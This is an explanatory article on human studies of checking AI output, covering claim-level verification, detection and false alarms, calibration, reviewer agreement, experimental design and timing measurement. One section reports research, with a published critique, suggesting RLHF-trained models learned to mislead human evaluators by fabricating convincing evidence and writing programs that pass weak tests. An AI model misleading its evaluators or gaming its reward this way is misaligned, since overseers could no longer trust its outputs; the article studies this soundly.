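# Human studies of checking AI output: verification time, detection of unsupported claims and agreement between reviewers

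## What does checking AI output involve, and what do the studies measure?

Checking AI output means deciding whether evidence supports the statements in AI-written text. The text may be a chatbot's short reply, a summary of a long document or a research report with hundreds of statements. Large language models, which write these texts, produce fluent prose whether or not the content is right, so an error can look like the correct sentences around it. Researchers study checking by giving people AI-written text and recording how long they take, which errors they find and how sure they are of their verdicts.

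Most users say they check AI output. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported doing it at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, polled 1,000 regular users of AI in the same month, and only 14 said they always checked. Both surveys rely on self-reports, which don't measure how well the checking works. It may miss some errors, since 11% of those who answered the question from Kelley and colleagues said they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they already know, and that would not catch an error that looks ordinary.

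### One short answer, claim by claim

*Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (Perez, 2026) includes a small example that shows the steps in checking AI output. In the system Perez built, a user clicks a point on a map, software compiles a data sheet about everything within walking distance, and a language model answers questions from that sheet. To explain his scoring, Perez wrote a two-sentence sample answer about a spot in central Paris.

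The reviewer first splits the answer into claims, which are statements that a reader can check individually. This answer contains six. For each claim, the reviewer looks for the matching entry in the data sheet, compares the two and records a verdict.

| Claim in the answer | What the data sheet holds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The area has 8,440 residents | 8,440 | Supported |
| Density is roughly 27,000 people per square kilometre | About 26,800 | Supported |
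| It is one of the liveliest corners of the Marais | No neighbourhood name | Unsupported, but a fair description of the place |
| It has over 90 restaurants | 79 | Unsupported and false |
| It has several bakeries | A count that fits | Supported |
| Three metro stations put the rest of the city within reach | Nothing on transport | Unsupported; the sheet cannot settle whether it is true |

In many studies, the reviewer's last step is to state how confident they are. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, asked "How sure are you?" after every verdict, on a scale from 1 to 5. A reviewer of the Paris answer might give a 5 for the restaurants, where two numbers clearly contradict each other, and a 3 for the liveliest corner of the Marais.

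Two studies of the same text can report different error rates, even if their reviewers agree on every fact, because they split the text into claims differently. *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) discusses a sentence about a company that bought two startups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. Suppose the source confirms the purchases but doesn't mention the motive. A reviewer who treats the sentence as one claim records one failure out of one, while a reviewer who separates the purchases from the motive records one out of two. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps each sentence whole and judges it by its weakest part.

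### Unsupported claims and false claims

Whether a claim is supported depends on the particular evidence it is checked against. Metropolitansky and Larson count a claim as fully supported if a careful reader would infer all of it from the source, without assumptions or outside knowledge. They label other claims "not fully supported", whether the source contradicts the claim, weakly suggests it or never mentions the subject. They use "inconclusive" when the sources themselves are ambiguous or in conflict.

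Factuality is correctness about the world. In the Paris answer, the claim about the Marais is correct but unsupported, because the model recalled the neighbourhood from its training and the data sheet never names it. Perez classifies the claim as correct recall and counts two errors in the answer, while a reviewer told only to check the answer against the sheet would count three.

A claim can also be false even when the cited source supports it. Huang and colleagues raise this about "deep research" reports, long documents that an AI agent compiles from many web sources. A reviewer who finds the statement in the cited paper has shown only that the paper supports it. The paper may still be out of date, disputed, or the only study to find that result.

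The usual term in this field, "hallucination", doesn't distinguish content that is unfaithful to a source from content that is false. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) finds no consensus on its definition. It reports that early work on language generation used the word for content unfaithful to a given source, and that later authors extended it to falsehoods of every kind. *HalluLens* (2025) proposes separating factuality, which concerns established knowledge, from hallucination, which concerns consistency with the model's input or training data. Anyone comparing two published hallucination rates first needs to check what each one counted.

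The reviewer's task also depends on where the evidence comes from. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the evidence was a single news article. For example, one article reported that putting out carrion for predators had cut raids on the nests of a threatened bird from 53% to 22%, and the reviewer had to judge whether the AI's summary of the main finding matched the article. *Verified, not generated* (2026), on AI study materials for a university course, notes that a fixed set of documents limits what the checker has to do.

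A reviewer who has read a short supplied source to the end can say that a claim is not in it, but failing to find support for a claim on the open web proves very little. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, had people use the web to check AI answers to questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. One answer included the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee. The annotators found a page explaining that users currently pay nothing, and they marked the claim "Refuted" as of 15 February 2026. The date matters because a fee could be introduced later, which would make the claim true. The other possible verdicts were "Supported" and "NotEnoughInfo". Annotators gave "NotEnoughInfo" to 29% of the claims, even though they had more than nine candidate pages per claim on average.

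### What the reviewer sees

Most of the experiments vary the checking aids that come with the answer. Plain model text is the answer alone, without citations, highlights, confidence marks or added checks. Annotated output is the same answer with aids such as links to sources, quoted passages, marks on doubtful phrases or a second AI's opinion.

Irons and colleagues compared three groups of 54 people, who all judged 15 AI-generated answers about three articles. One group had the full article, with nothing pointing them to the relevant passage. Another saw the three paragraphs that a search algorithm ranked as most relevant to the answer. The third saw only a language model's explanation of why the answer was or was not correct.

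### Five outcomes

Verification time is the time between a reviewer seeing a claim or document and recording a verdict. It is the easiest outcome to measure and the one that determines how much checking costs.

Detection is the share of unsupported or wrong claims that the reviewer flags. Studies also need to measure false alarms, because a reviewer who flags every claim will catch every error.

Uncertainty recognition is the reviewer's ability to identify the parts of an answer that are doubtful, or that the system has marked as doubtful. Reviewers may not recognize uncertainty even when the system marks it. When Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users about AI confidence percentages, some took the figure as the probability that the answer was correct, while others took it as the proportion of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One participant assumed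 that high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to.

Calibration is how closely a reviewer's stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that are right. If a well-calibrated reviewer is 90% sure of each of a hundred verdicts, about ninety of them should be right.

Agreement is how often different reviewers give the same verdict on the same item, and researchers usually correct it for matches expected by chance.

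A study that reports only one or two of these measures can mislead badly. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the group with AI explanations took 25.4 seconds per correct verdict, against 45.8 for the group with the full article. Their overall accuracy was 80.8% against 85.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant, and the two groups were about equally confident. The explanations compare well on those three measures, but the published averages imply that the group using them caught only about 40% of the wrong answers, while the full-article group caught nearly three quarters. By design, 30% of the answers were wrong, yet the explanation group accepted 86.5% of all answers. Much of this difference doesn't show up in overall accuracy, because the explanation group hardly ever rejected a correct answer and most of the answers were correct.

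Agreement between reviewers doesn't guarantee accuracy, because people can agree on a mistake. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 people research the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with several people checking each sentence. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict raised that to 80.6%, but the majority was still wrong on nearly a fifth of the sentences.

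### Where the right answers come from

To judge whether a reviewer's verdict on a claim is wrong, researchers need a reference label, which is the verdict they treat as correct. In experiments on checking, they set these labels independently of the reviewers being tested and then score the reviewers against them.

Researchers can get dependable labels by planting the errors themselves. Irons and colleagues instructed a language model to produce plausible but incorrect answers, and a team member checked each one. This makes the labels about as reliable as labels can be, though the errors are artificial. Jain and colleagues instead used naturally occurring sentences with "golden" labels from high-quality raters, so the errors are real but the labels depend on the raters' accuracy.

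In annotation studies, by contrast, the reviewers' own verdicts become the labels, usually to build a test set for automated checkers. Niwa and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 1,913 claims and merged the results by rule. If one annotator found a passage that settled the claim and the other two found nothing, they used that annotator's verdict, reasoning that a verdict with evidence outweighs a failed search. If annotators found evidence on opposite sides, they used the majority verdict. Checking cost about $7.50 per claim, or about $85 for an average chatbot answer of 11.3 claims. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of misattributed numbers in papers by AI research agents, had two annotators and did not resolve their disagreements. It uses the first annotator's verdicts as the reference and adds a second calculation limited to the claims on which both agreed.

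An annotation study of this kind can measure cost, time and agreement, but it needs an outside standard to measure how accurate its annotators were. Niwa and colleagues had two more people relabel 50 claims, and all three sets of labels matched on 94% of them. The two relabelers were given the passages that the original annotators had relied on, so the exercise tested whether people read a passage the same way but didn't test the search for evidence.

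Huang and colleagues measured annotators' accuracy by hiding claims with known answers among the ordinary ones. The annotators were PhD-level specialists who checked reports in their own fields and knew there were hidden tests. They labeled 60.8% of the known-answer claims correctly. The researchers had inserted errors, often subtle ones, into four out of five of these claims, so the result doesn't measure how often experts mislabel claims in general. Still, accuracy this low makes a single expert's verdict an unreliable reference for claims of that difficulty.

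Automated checkers do not yet solve the problem, because they can disagree about which claims are unsupported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the search product Reddit Answers, ran two checkers on the same 2,000 claims. One flagged 28.8% of the claims as unsupported and the other flagged 11.0%. Both flagged the same 8.7%.

### Who uses the results

*Using a Human-AI Teaming Approach to Create and Curate Scientific Datasets* (Bölücü, Irons and colleagues, 2026) describes SCILIRE, a CSIRO system that extracts data from scientific papers into tables for researchers to correct. It shows the three best-matching paragraphs for an extracted value and offers an AI explanation on request. The CSIRO experiment tested much the same aids, and the two had opposite effects on how readily people accepted an answer.

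Organisations that require human review are another audience. One respondent to Kelley and colleagues said company policy required them to check every response. In *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, a partner in a legal services firm said they had a librarian confirm with the official gazette and the government printers that legislation was still current.

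Since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Morais Leitão, the EU's AI Act has required organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest to disclose its origin. The requirement does not apply if the text has had human review or editorial control and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission issued guidelines on 20 July. The law firm Orrick's briefing *EU AI Act* (2026) describes them as non-binding, and Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, says they call for substantive rather than cursory review. An organisation could use detection rates as one way to show whether its review is substantive.

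Developers train AI models on people's ratings of model answers and use similar ratings to test the finished models. Jain and colleagues warn that when raters can no longer judge the answers reliably, training may reward text that only looks good, including misleading text.

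## How is an experiment on checking AI output designed?

In an experiment on checking AI output, researchers give reviewers two or more versions of the same kind of AI-written text and compare how well the reviewers check each version. The design of the experiment affects the result, sometimes as much as the checking aid does.

### The comparison condition

If one group gets text with quoted source passages and the other gets plain text with no source, the first group will probably catch more unsupported claims, but a bare link to the source might have helped just as much. When the comparison group has the full source, as in the experiment by Irons and colleagues, the difference shows how much it helps to point people to the right passage. A comparison with an existing tool, such as a search engine, shows whether people who use that tool should switch, but gives less evidence about why.

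In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) had 192 people answer medical questions with the help of AI answers. One group saw the AI's uncertainty for the whole answer, one saw it for each reasoning step, one saw it for each word, and a fourth saw none. All four groups could also open links and search Google. The study therefore measures what uncertainty marks add for people who already have other ways to check. The marks might work differently for someone who has only the answer.

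The comparison group should also work at the same time as the others. Jain and colleagues ran a new unassisted group in each wave of their study, because performance can change with the time of day, the day of the week and practice. Unassisted accuracy rose from 75.1% in the first wave to 82.7% in the third, with raters from the same pool. Compared with the first-wave baseline, an aid tested in the third wave could have seemed to add more than seven points even if it had no effect.

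### Identical wording

A model that has to cite sources often writes a different answer from one that doesn't, and reviewers may then catch more errors only because one answer is clearer or shorter. Researchers can avoid this problem by generating the text once and adding the annotations afterwards. Villavicencio and colleagues did this, but they could not hold everything else constant. The whole-answer score was the model's own estimate, shown as a bar, while the word-level scores came from the probability of each word and were shown as a heat map. A difference between those groups could come from the level of detail, the method of estimation or the graphic. The researchers argue that each level needs its own method in practice.

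A study that tests the effect of wording cannot keep the wording identical across conditions. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, compared six layouts of a model's reasoning, from a bare answer to a plan followed by its steps. They used one model throughout and kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that it solved correctly in all six layouts. This removes differences in correctness but probably favours easy problems, on which reviewers may do better than usual.

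### Who sees which version

In a between-subjects experiment, each reviewer works in one condition, so nothing they learn there can affect results in the other. But the groups will differ somewhat by chance in skill and care, so the study needs more people. In a within-subjects experiment, everyone works in both conditions and researchers compare each person with themselves. This takes fewer reviewers, but practice, fatigue and habit can carry over between conditions. Someone who has just worked with quoted passages may keep looking for them when they get the plain text.

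Counterbalancing spreads order effects evenly across the two versions. Half the reviewers start with plain text and half with annotated text. Because checking a claim once affects how a reviewer checks it again, researchers also split the documents into two sets and swap which set appears in which version. Counterbalancing doesn't fix a lopsided effect, where reading annotated text changes how people later read plain text but not the reverse. To look for one, researchers can analyse only the first half of each session, before anyone has seen the other version.

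### Seeded errors and natural errors

Researchers often insert errors into the text themselves because natural ones are infrequent, unpredictable, different from model to model and costly to label, as *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) explains. Irons and colleagues had no natural errors to test because the model they used answered all 15 questions correctly. Researchers who insert errors also know exactly where each one is and can put the same one into every version.

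*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tests AI reviewers on scientific manuscripts with several kinds of deliberately inserted error. One error changes a speed-up from 2.25 times to 2.5 times in one place but leaves the correct figure in the results section. Another changes the claim that a method "performs comparably to prior methods" to say that it "consistently surpasses all prior methods".

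A number swap like the first example can be easier to catch than a model's own mistake. The two figures contradict each other, so an attentive reader can spot the problem without opening the source. Numbers are also quick to look up, and a reviewer who has found two altered ones may check the rest and skim everything else. Natural errors are often less obvious because a model writes each sentence to fit the text before it, including any mistake, so the rest of the answer tends to be consistent with the error. Some natural errors also have no corresponding passage in the source to check against. For example, one Google AI summary stated that tickets for the Coachella festival were available on a site called AXS, which none of the cited pages mentioned. A reviewer has to read every cited page to establish that.

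A number swap can also be harder to catch than some natural errors, such as an answer that contradicts itself halfway through. If an experimenter changes a basketball player's 14 rebounds to 12, the sentence reads as well as before and general knowledge of basketball doesn't help, so only a reviewer who looks up the figure will notice.

Creating errors that are hard enough to make a useful test takes several attempts. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), researchers inserted 100 errors into psychology papers, but AI systems caught the first batch so easily that the test was useless. To make harder errors, the researchers had to delete text, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its key measure. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) warns that contradictions a language model writes into papers may read unnaturally and so stand out. People rated 50 of these contradictions for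 naturalness and gave lower ratings for how well the passage flowed. Any study can check for this problem by showing people the text without the source and asking which sentences have been altered. If they guess better than chance, the errors are recognizable by style alone.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes an error-seeding plan that would also suit human reviewers. Each paper exists in four copies. One has no seeded errors and is used to measure false alarms. Each of the other three contains one general, one mathematical, one numerical and one citation error, and each type is subtle in one copy, clear in another and blatant in the third. This balances the types, but according to the paper, the mix may not match natural errors, and a "subtle" error of one type may be harder to find than a "subtle" error of another.

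Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that an automated detector's score depends on both the detector and the test set. A human detection rate likewise depends on the errors as well as the reviewers. A study that includes both seeded and natural errors can report a separate rate for each.

### Wen et al. and persuasive errors

Natural errors may also become harder to catch as developers train a model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. Live ratings are too expensive, so the training usually uses an automatic substitute called a reward model. Wen and colleagues had people judge answers from before and after the training, without telling them which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to judge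 each answer about a long passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each computer program.

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on a passage, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions on a passage, reward based on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

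These figures, which the paper calls "false positive rates", measure missed errors rather than false alarms. In the first row, the detection rate fell from 59.0% to 34.9%. Lower effort doesn't explain the drop, since evaluators used the full three minutes in both cases and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. That model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Its faulty programs could pass all of an evaluator's three to five tests, while the earlier model's typically failed the first.

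Wen and colleagues concluded that standard RLHF can teach a model to mislead people unintentionally. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later inspected the code and disputed this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training had cut the passages so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from them, and the reward model never saw the passages. This left the model little way to increase its reward except by learning to sound right. When Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaming its reward. The newer model may account for part of this. When they kept it and shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the gaming did not return.

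The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues. They said that truncation is common where computing power is limited, and that hiding the passage from the reward model simulates people who have no time to read it.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study. The human study's results still show that people can miss far more errors from one version of a model than from another, but they are weak evidence that ordinary training has this effect. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related pattern in what models write. After RLHF, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating, and on one benchmark empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading use of true statements all became more common. Researchers who test people on natural errors should therefore name the model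 that made them, because detection rates may differ for the next version.

### The base rate

To choose a realistic base rate, researchers need to know how often deployed systems make unsupported claims. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, studied the AI summaries that Google displays above its search results. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026 they ran 55,393 trending searches, collected the summaries and split them into 98,020 claims. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of these claims. The pages did not address 7.0% of all claims, contradicted 2.7% and conflicted with each other on 1.4%.

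A language model checked the claims. Two people re-examined 100 of its verdicts, and their final labels matched 98 of them. The reported rate of unsupported claims may still be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded social media and video pages, including YouTube, the most frequently cited site. A claim supported only by a YouTube video could therefore count as unsupported. A large share of the searches were about sport and entertainment, so the rate may be different for medical or legal questions.

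Most experiments use a higher base rate of errors than Google's 11%. Irons and colleagues used 30%, and Villavicencio and colleagues used 50%. At Google's rate, 20 claims contain only about two errors, too few to measure one reviewer's detection rate. But the base rate affects how overall accuracy should be interpreted. Someone who accepts every claim without reading it is 50% accurate if half the claims are wrong and 89% accurate at Google's rate. A high base rate may also change behaviour, because reviewers who keep finding errors are likely to grow suspicious and flag more claims, whether correct or not. Experiments could then overstate both detection and false alarms compared with everyday use.

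The number of errors should also vary between documents. If every document contains exactly one, reviewers will learn to stop once they have found it.

### Reference labels

The people who set the reference labels should not see a claim's annotations or know which condition it will appear in. A highlighted passage can sway them just as it sways a reviewer, and the labels would then favour the annotated version. The labellers should finish before the experiment starts. If reviewers' responses later reveal a bad label, someone who doesn't know the conditions should correct it for all versions of the claim.

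Researchers who seed errors in AI output still need labels for the rest of the text. If an unaltered sentence contains a natural error that they missed, a reviewer who correctly flags it is scored as raising a false alarm.

Choosing which sentences to include can also distort the material. Jain and colleagues labelled each sentence by the majority verdict of three trained raters, and discarded any sentence that even one of them thought needed no assessment. Discarding these sentences makes the labels cleaner, but it removes borderline cases that reviewers would meet in real text.

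### Training, pay and exclusions

Training before the task should be the same in every condition. In the study by Jain and colleagues, all participants took a tutorial and had to pass a quiz, but the assisted groups also read a warning that the assistant could make mistakes. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the assistant and the warning.

Payment affects speed, effort and stated confidence. A fixed fee per claim rewards haste, which would distort verification times. Bonuses for accuracy may help less than researchers hope. Jain and colleagues offered some raters double pay for reaching 80% accuracy. On the sentences where the AI assistant's confidence was lowest, raters working without the assistant were right 68.9% of the time with the bonus and 67.3% without the bonus, a difference that was not statistically significant. The bonus did help on the sentences in this group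 that the assistant got wrong, which were also harder for people, raising accuracy from 61.4% to 67.1%.

Wen and colleagues tied the programming evaluators' pay to their confidence. At full confidence, a correct verdict earned $9 and a wrong one $1. At 75% confidence, a correct verdict earned $4 and a wrong one $2. An answer of "unsure" earned $2. Under this scheme, an evaluator who is 60% sure expects $5.80 from claiming full confidence and $3.20 from claiming 75%, and claiming full confidence pays best even for an evaluator who is guessing. The researchers wanted to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence ratings as true probabilities. A study of calibration needs a proper scoring rule, a payment scheme that earns people the most on average when they report what they actually believe.

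Exclusions can undo the benefits of random assignment. Villavicencio and colleagues removed 83 of their 275 recruits for failing screening or attention checks. Losing this many people is less of a problem if the checks come before people see their condition, because the condition can't then affect who is excluded. Irons and colleagues also excluded people for not using the evidence, and their rule had to differ between groups. Reviewers with the full article had to open it once, while the others had to open the aid for at least four of an article's five answers. A study with rules like this measures the effect on people who use an aid as intended, but an organisation buying the tool also needs to know about those who ignore it. Researchers can report the results with and without the excluded people.

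### Preregistration

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, main outcome, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. Without it, researchers can try several analyses and report only the one that gave the result they wanted, perhaps without noticing. Studies of checking are especially open to this because they have many outcomes. If an aid has no effect and researchers run five independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, they have a 23% chance of at least one "significant" result.

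Researchers can still explore their data if they label the results as exploratory. For example, Villavicencio and colleagues found that people were more confident in their own answers than in the AI's. They had not planned this comparison, so they reported it separately.

### Mixed-effects models and sample size

Verdicts in these experiments are not independent, because a careful reviewer tends to do well on every claim and an obvious error is easy for every reviewer to catch. Ordinary significance tests require independent verdicts, so using one here makes the results look more certain than they are.

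A mixed-effects model takes both kinds of overlap into account. For correct and incorrect verdicts, it has this form:

log-odds of a correct verdict = baseline + effect of annotation + reviewer's adjustment + claim's adjustment

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of being right and the chance of being wrong. The researchers want to know the effect of annotation, which the model treats as the same for everyone. The two adjustments are called random intercepts. One shifts the starting point for each reviewer and the other shifts it for each claim, and the model assumes that both follow a bell curve around zero. Researchers study detection by fitting the model to only the wrong claims, and false alarms by fitting it to only the correct ones.

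Adjusting for the claim matters because researchers want to generalise to new claims as well as new people. When Jain and colleagues compared forms of assistance, their model had random intercepts for participants but not for sentences, so strictly the tests apply only to the sentences they used. Models can also include random slopes, which let the estimated effect of annotation vary between reviewers. Villavicencio and colleagues left them out because eight yes-or-no results per person are too few to estimate them reliably. If the effect does vary, leaving out random slopes can make the result look too certain.

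Overlap between verdicts also determines how many reviewers a study needs. The design effect measures how much information is lost when each reviewer judges several claims:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the number of claims per reviewer, and ICC (intraclass correlation) is the correlation among one reviewer's judgements. The ICC is 0 if a reviewer's result on one claim doesn't help predict their results on others, and 1 if each reviewer is either always right or always wrong.

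Suppose 40 reviewers judge 20 claims each, and the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.20, the value Villavicencio and colleagues assumed when planning their study. The design effect is then 1 + 19 × 0.20 = 4.8, so the 800 judgements carry about as much information as 800 ÷ 4.8 ≈ 167 independent ones.

Giving each reviewer more claims adds little information. If the same 40 people judge 40 claims each instead of 20, the total doubles to 1,600 judgements, but the effective number rises only from about 167 to about 182, and it can never exceed 200. If 80 people judge 20 claims each, the effective number doubles to about 333. This formula accounts only for correlation between judgements by the same reviewer, so a study also needs a good number of different claims.

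### A complete two-condition study

The following plan compares plain and annotated text and measures all five outcomes. The material is 40 short AI-written summaries, each with five claims and one source document. In the plain version, reviewers see the summary and can open the full source. The annotated version keeps the same wording and source but adds a quoted passage beside each claim and marks the claims that the software rates as doubtful. The researchers seed the errors before the software adds the annotations, so that it processes a seeded error like any other sentence.

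The researchers arrange the summaries in ten sets of four. The summaries in each set contain zero, one, two and three unsupported claims, so six of the set's 20 claims are unsupported. The researchers don't tell reviewers this base rate of 30%. Half of the 60 unsupported claims are natural errors and half are seeded. Each set also contains four supported claims that accurately report a tentative finding, to measure how well reviewers recognize uncertainty. Two people who never see the annotations label all 200 claims and settle their disagreements before the study begins.

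The researchers recruit 120 reviewers and pay them by the hour, plus a small bonus calculated with a proper scoring rule. Reviewers complete attention checks before they see the first summary. Each reviewer judges two sets, one plain and one annotated. The researchers balance the order of the versions and which set appears in which version, so every claim gets 12 verdicts in each version.

| Outcome | What the reviewer does | What the researchers compare |
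|---|---|---|
| Verification time | Judges one claim at a time while software records the time | Typical time per claim, including wrong verdicts |
| Detection | Marks each claim as supported or unsupported | Detection rate and false-alarm rate, separately |
| Uncertainty recognition | Ticks a box if the evidence for a claim is tentative | Share of tentative claims ticked, and share of other supported claims ticked by mistake |
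| Calibration | States the chance, from 50% to 100%, that the verdict is right | Stated confidence against the share of correct verdicts |
| Agreement | Works alone, on claims that others also judge | Agreement among the 12 verdicts on each claim, corrected for chance |

The preregistration names the detection rate as the main outcome, to be reported alongside false alarms. Each version yields 720 verdicts on unsupported claims, six from each reviewer. With an ICC of 0.20, the design effect is 2.0, so these are equivalent to 360 independent verdicts. If detection is around 60%, the study would have roughly an 80% chance of finding a true difference of ten percentage points. This estimate is rough because differences between claims reduce precision, while comparing reviewers with themselves increases it. A pilot with about 20 people would provide realistic values for a simulation and show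 whether the seeded errors are too easy to spot.

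## How is verification time measured?

Researchers who measure verification time have to decide which work to time and how to handle interruptions, unfinished trials and wrong verdicts. These decisions can change which version of a text looks faster to check.

### Where the clock starts and stops

In some studies, reviewers have to correct the text or write down what is wrong with it, in addition to reading, searching and deciding. This extra work can take longer than the check.

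*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used two consecutive timers for people reviewing an AI assistant's recommendations. *HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026) studied how people check the answers of web agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on websites. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) timed staff at a French bank as they looked up facts in an AI model's test results, first in the raw files and then on a dashboard.

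| Study | Start | Stop | Work that the time includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues | Previous button press or page load | Verdict on one answer | Reading, searching, deciding |
| Zheng and colleagues, review time | Assistant has delivered its answer | Participant confirms having read it | Reading and any checking |
| Zheng and colleagues, evaluation time | Evaluation page opens | Participant submits the page | Further checking, deciding, writing requests, rating confidence |
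| Zhang and colleagues | Task begins | Participant submits a final answer | Reading, searching, correcting |
| Quériaux and colleagues | Participant presses "start" | Participant submits an answer | Searching and answering |

Timing each claim separately works badly when several claims share a source. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, participants judged five answers about each article. Someone who read the whole article before judging the first answer would have a long time for that answer and short times for the other four. Those times would be meaningful only as an average over all five answers.

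Timing the check of a whole document avoids this problem but includes time spent on other work. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 22 people checked a data-heavy article about films with a set of AI and manual tools. Sessions averaged 24.3 minutes and six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, but that time included choosing which claims to check and explaining the reasoning aloud. One participant gave 11 verdicts in 26 minutes, and another gave four in 27.

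When several people share the work, their combined time differs from the elapsed time. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports that one reviewer took 1,176 minutes to screen 1,131 research records, while a team needed 1,628 minutes of combined time, 38% more, though it may have finished sooner. The first figure leaves out breaks, and the second leaves out about three hours of meetings and practice.

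### Why the mean and the median can disagree

Most verdicts take a moderate time and a few take very long. In *Modelling and Using Response Times in Online Courses* (2018), the middle half of first response times stretched from 30 to 670 seconds. A few slow verdicts can then decide the result of a comparison, as in this invented example:

| Version | Seven verdict times (seconds) | Mean | Median |
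|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 28, 32, 35, 40, 44, 48, 53 | 40 | 40 |
| Annotated text | 18, 20, 24, 26, 30, 42, 190 | 50 | 26 |

The annotated text has a 25% longer mean checking time but a 35% shorter median. The difference comes from the verdict that took 190 seconds. If the reviewer was interrupted, the median is the better measure. If the reviewer was working out why a quoted passage contradicted the claim, those 190 seconds are part of the checking time. At a mean of 50 seconds, 1,000 claims take almost 14 hours to check, but a manager who planned from the median would set aside about seven.

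Researchers often analyse the logarithms of the times, which reduces the influence of very slow responses. In the online-course data, this removed nearly all of the skew. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean, which is 39 seconds for the plain text above and 34 for the annotated text. *Does it matter if you answer slowly?* (2010) points out that the geometric mean is close to the median when the logarithms follow a bell curve. Here, with only seven verdicts, one of them extreme, it is still well above the median. A difference between average logarithms converts back into a ratio, so a study of this kind would report that checking the annotated text took 0.87 times as long as checking the plain text.

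Quériaux and colleagues instead took each of the ten participants' median time per question, then the median of those ten values. This was 56 seconds with the raw files and 30 seconds with the dashboard. The difference was not statistically significant, and three participants were slower with the dashboard.

### Interruptions, time limits and unfinished trials

Software can pause the clock when a reviewer leaves the window or stops using the mouse. This can leave out time spent verifying, because the reviewer may be reading a long source or searching for evidence elsewhere. A study can report its results both including and excluding the paused periods.

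Studies also need a rule for very short times. Irons and colleagues removed any article for which a participant gave all five answers in less than 30 seconds total. Zheng and colleagues instead made participants wait at least 20 seconds before moving on to the evaluation page, which hides any difference between people who would have moved on sooner.

A time limit can hide differences among the slowest responses. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators used their full three minutes on a passage both before and after the model's RLHF training, so their times could not show whether the later answers were harder to judge. *Distribution of Human Response Times* (2013) found a similar distortion in simple laboratory tasks, where a four-second limit appeared to cut off some of the slowest responses.

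When a trial reaches the time limit, researchers know only that the reviewer needed at least that long. Statisticians call such a time censored. Dropping these trials, or recording them as if the reviewer had finished at the limit, makes the slower condition look faster than it is. Researchers can still use the median if fewer than half of the trials are unfinished, and they can use survival analysis to include the partial information from unfinished trials.

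People who give up early are a bigger problem for measuring time, because they probably stop on the questions that would have taken them longest. One participant in the bank study had a median of 8.5 seconds per question with the raw files and 3 seconds with the dashboard, but gave up on seven of the twelve questions and got one of six right in each condition. Quériaux and colleagues counted abandoned questions as wrong and left them out of the paired time comparison. They could not correct for the four people who quit the study, all before using the dashboard. If those four found the raw files especially slow, the study understates how much time the dashboard saves.

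### Speed and accuracy

Reviewers can nearly always go faster by looking at less evidence, so a verification time means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Time pressure may also make people rely on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI advice in pathology, participants gave the advice more weight when they were short of time. But faster decisions are not always less accurate. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people under time pressure decided faster, and with similar accuracy, if they saw the AI's recommendation before making up their own minds.

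Some studies measure time only for correct verdicts, because a quick wrong answer is not a successful check. This can bias comparisons between conditions with different error rates. Suppose reviewers check 70 easy claims at 20 seconds each and 30 hard claims at 60 seconds each, and these times are the same in two conditions. In the first condition they judge every claim correctly, and their mean time is 32 seconds. In the second they judge all the easy claims correctly but only 10 of the hard ones. The mean time for their correct verdicts is 25 seconds, so the second condition looks 22% faster even though reviewers spent the same time on each type of claim.

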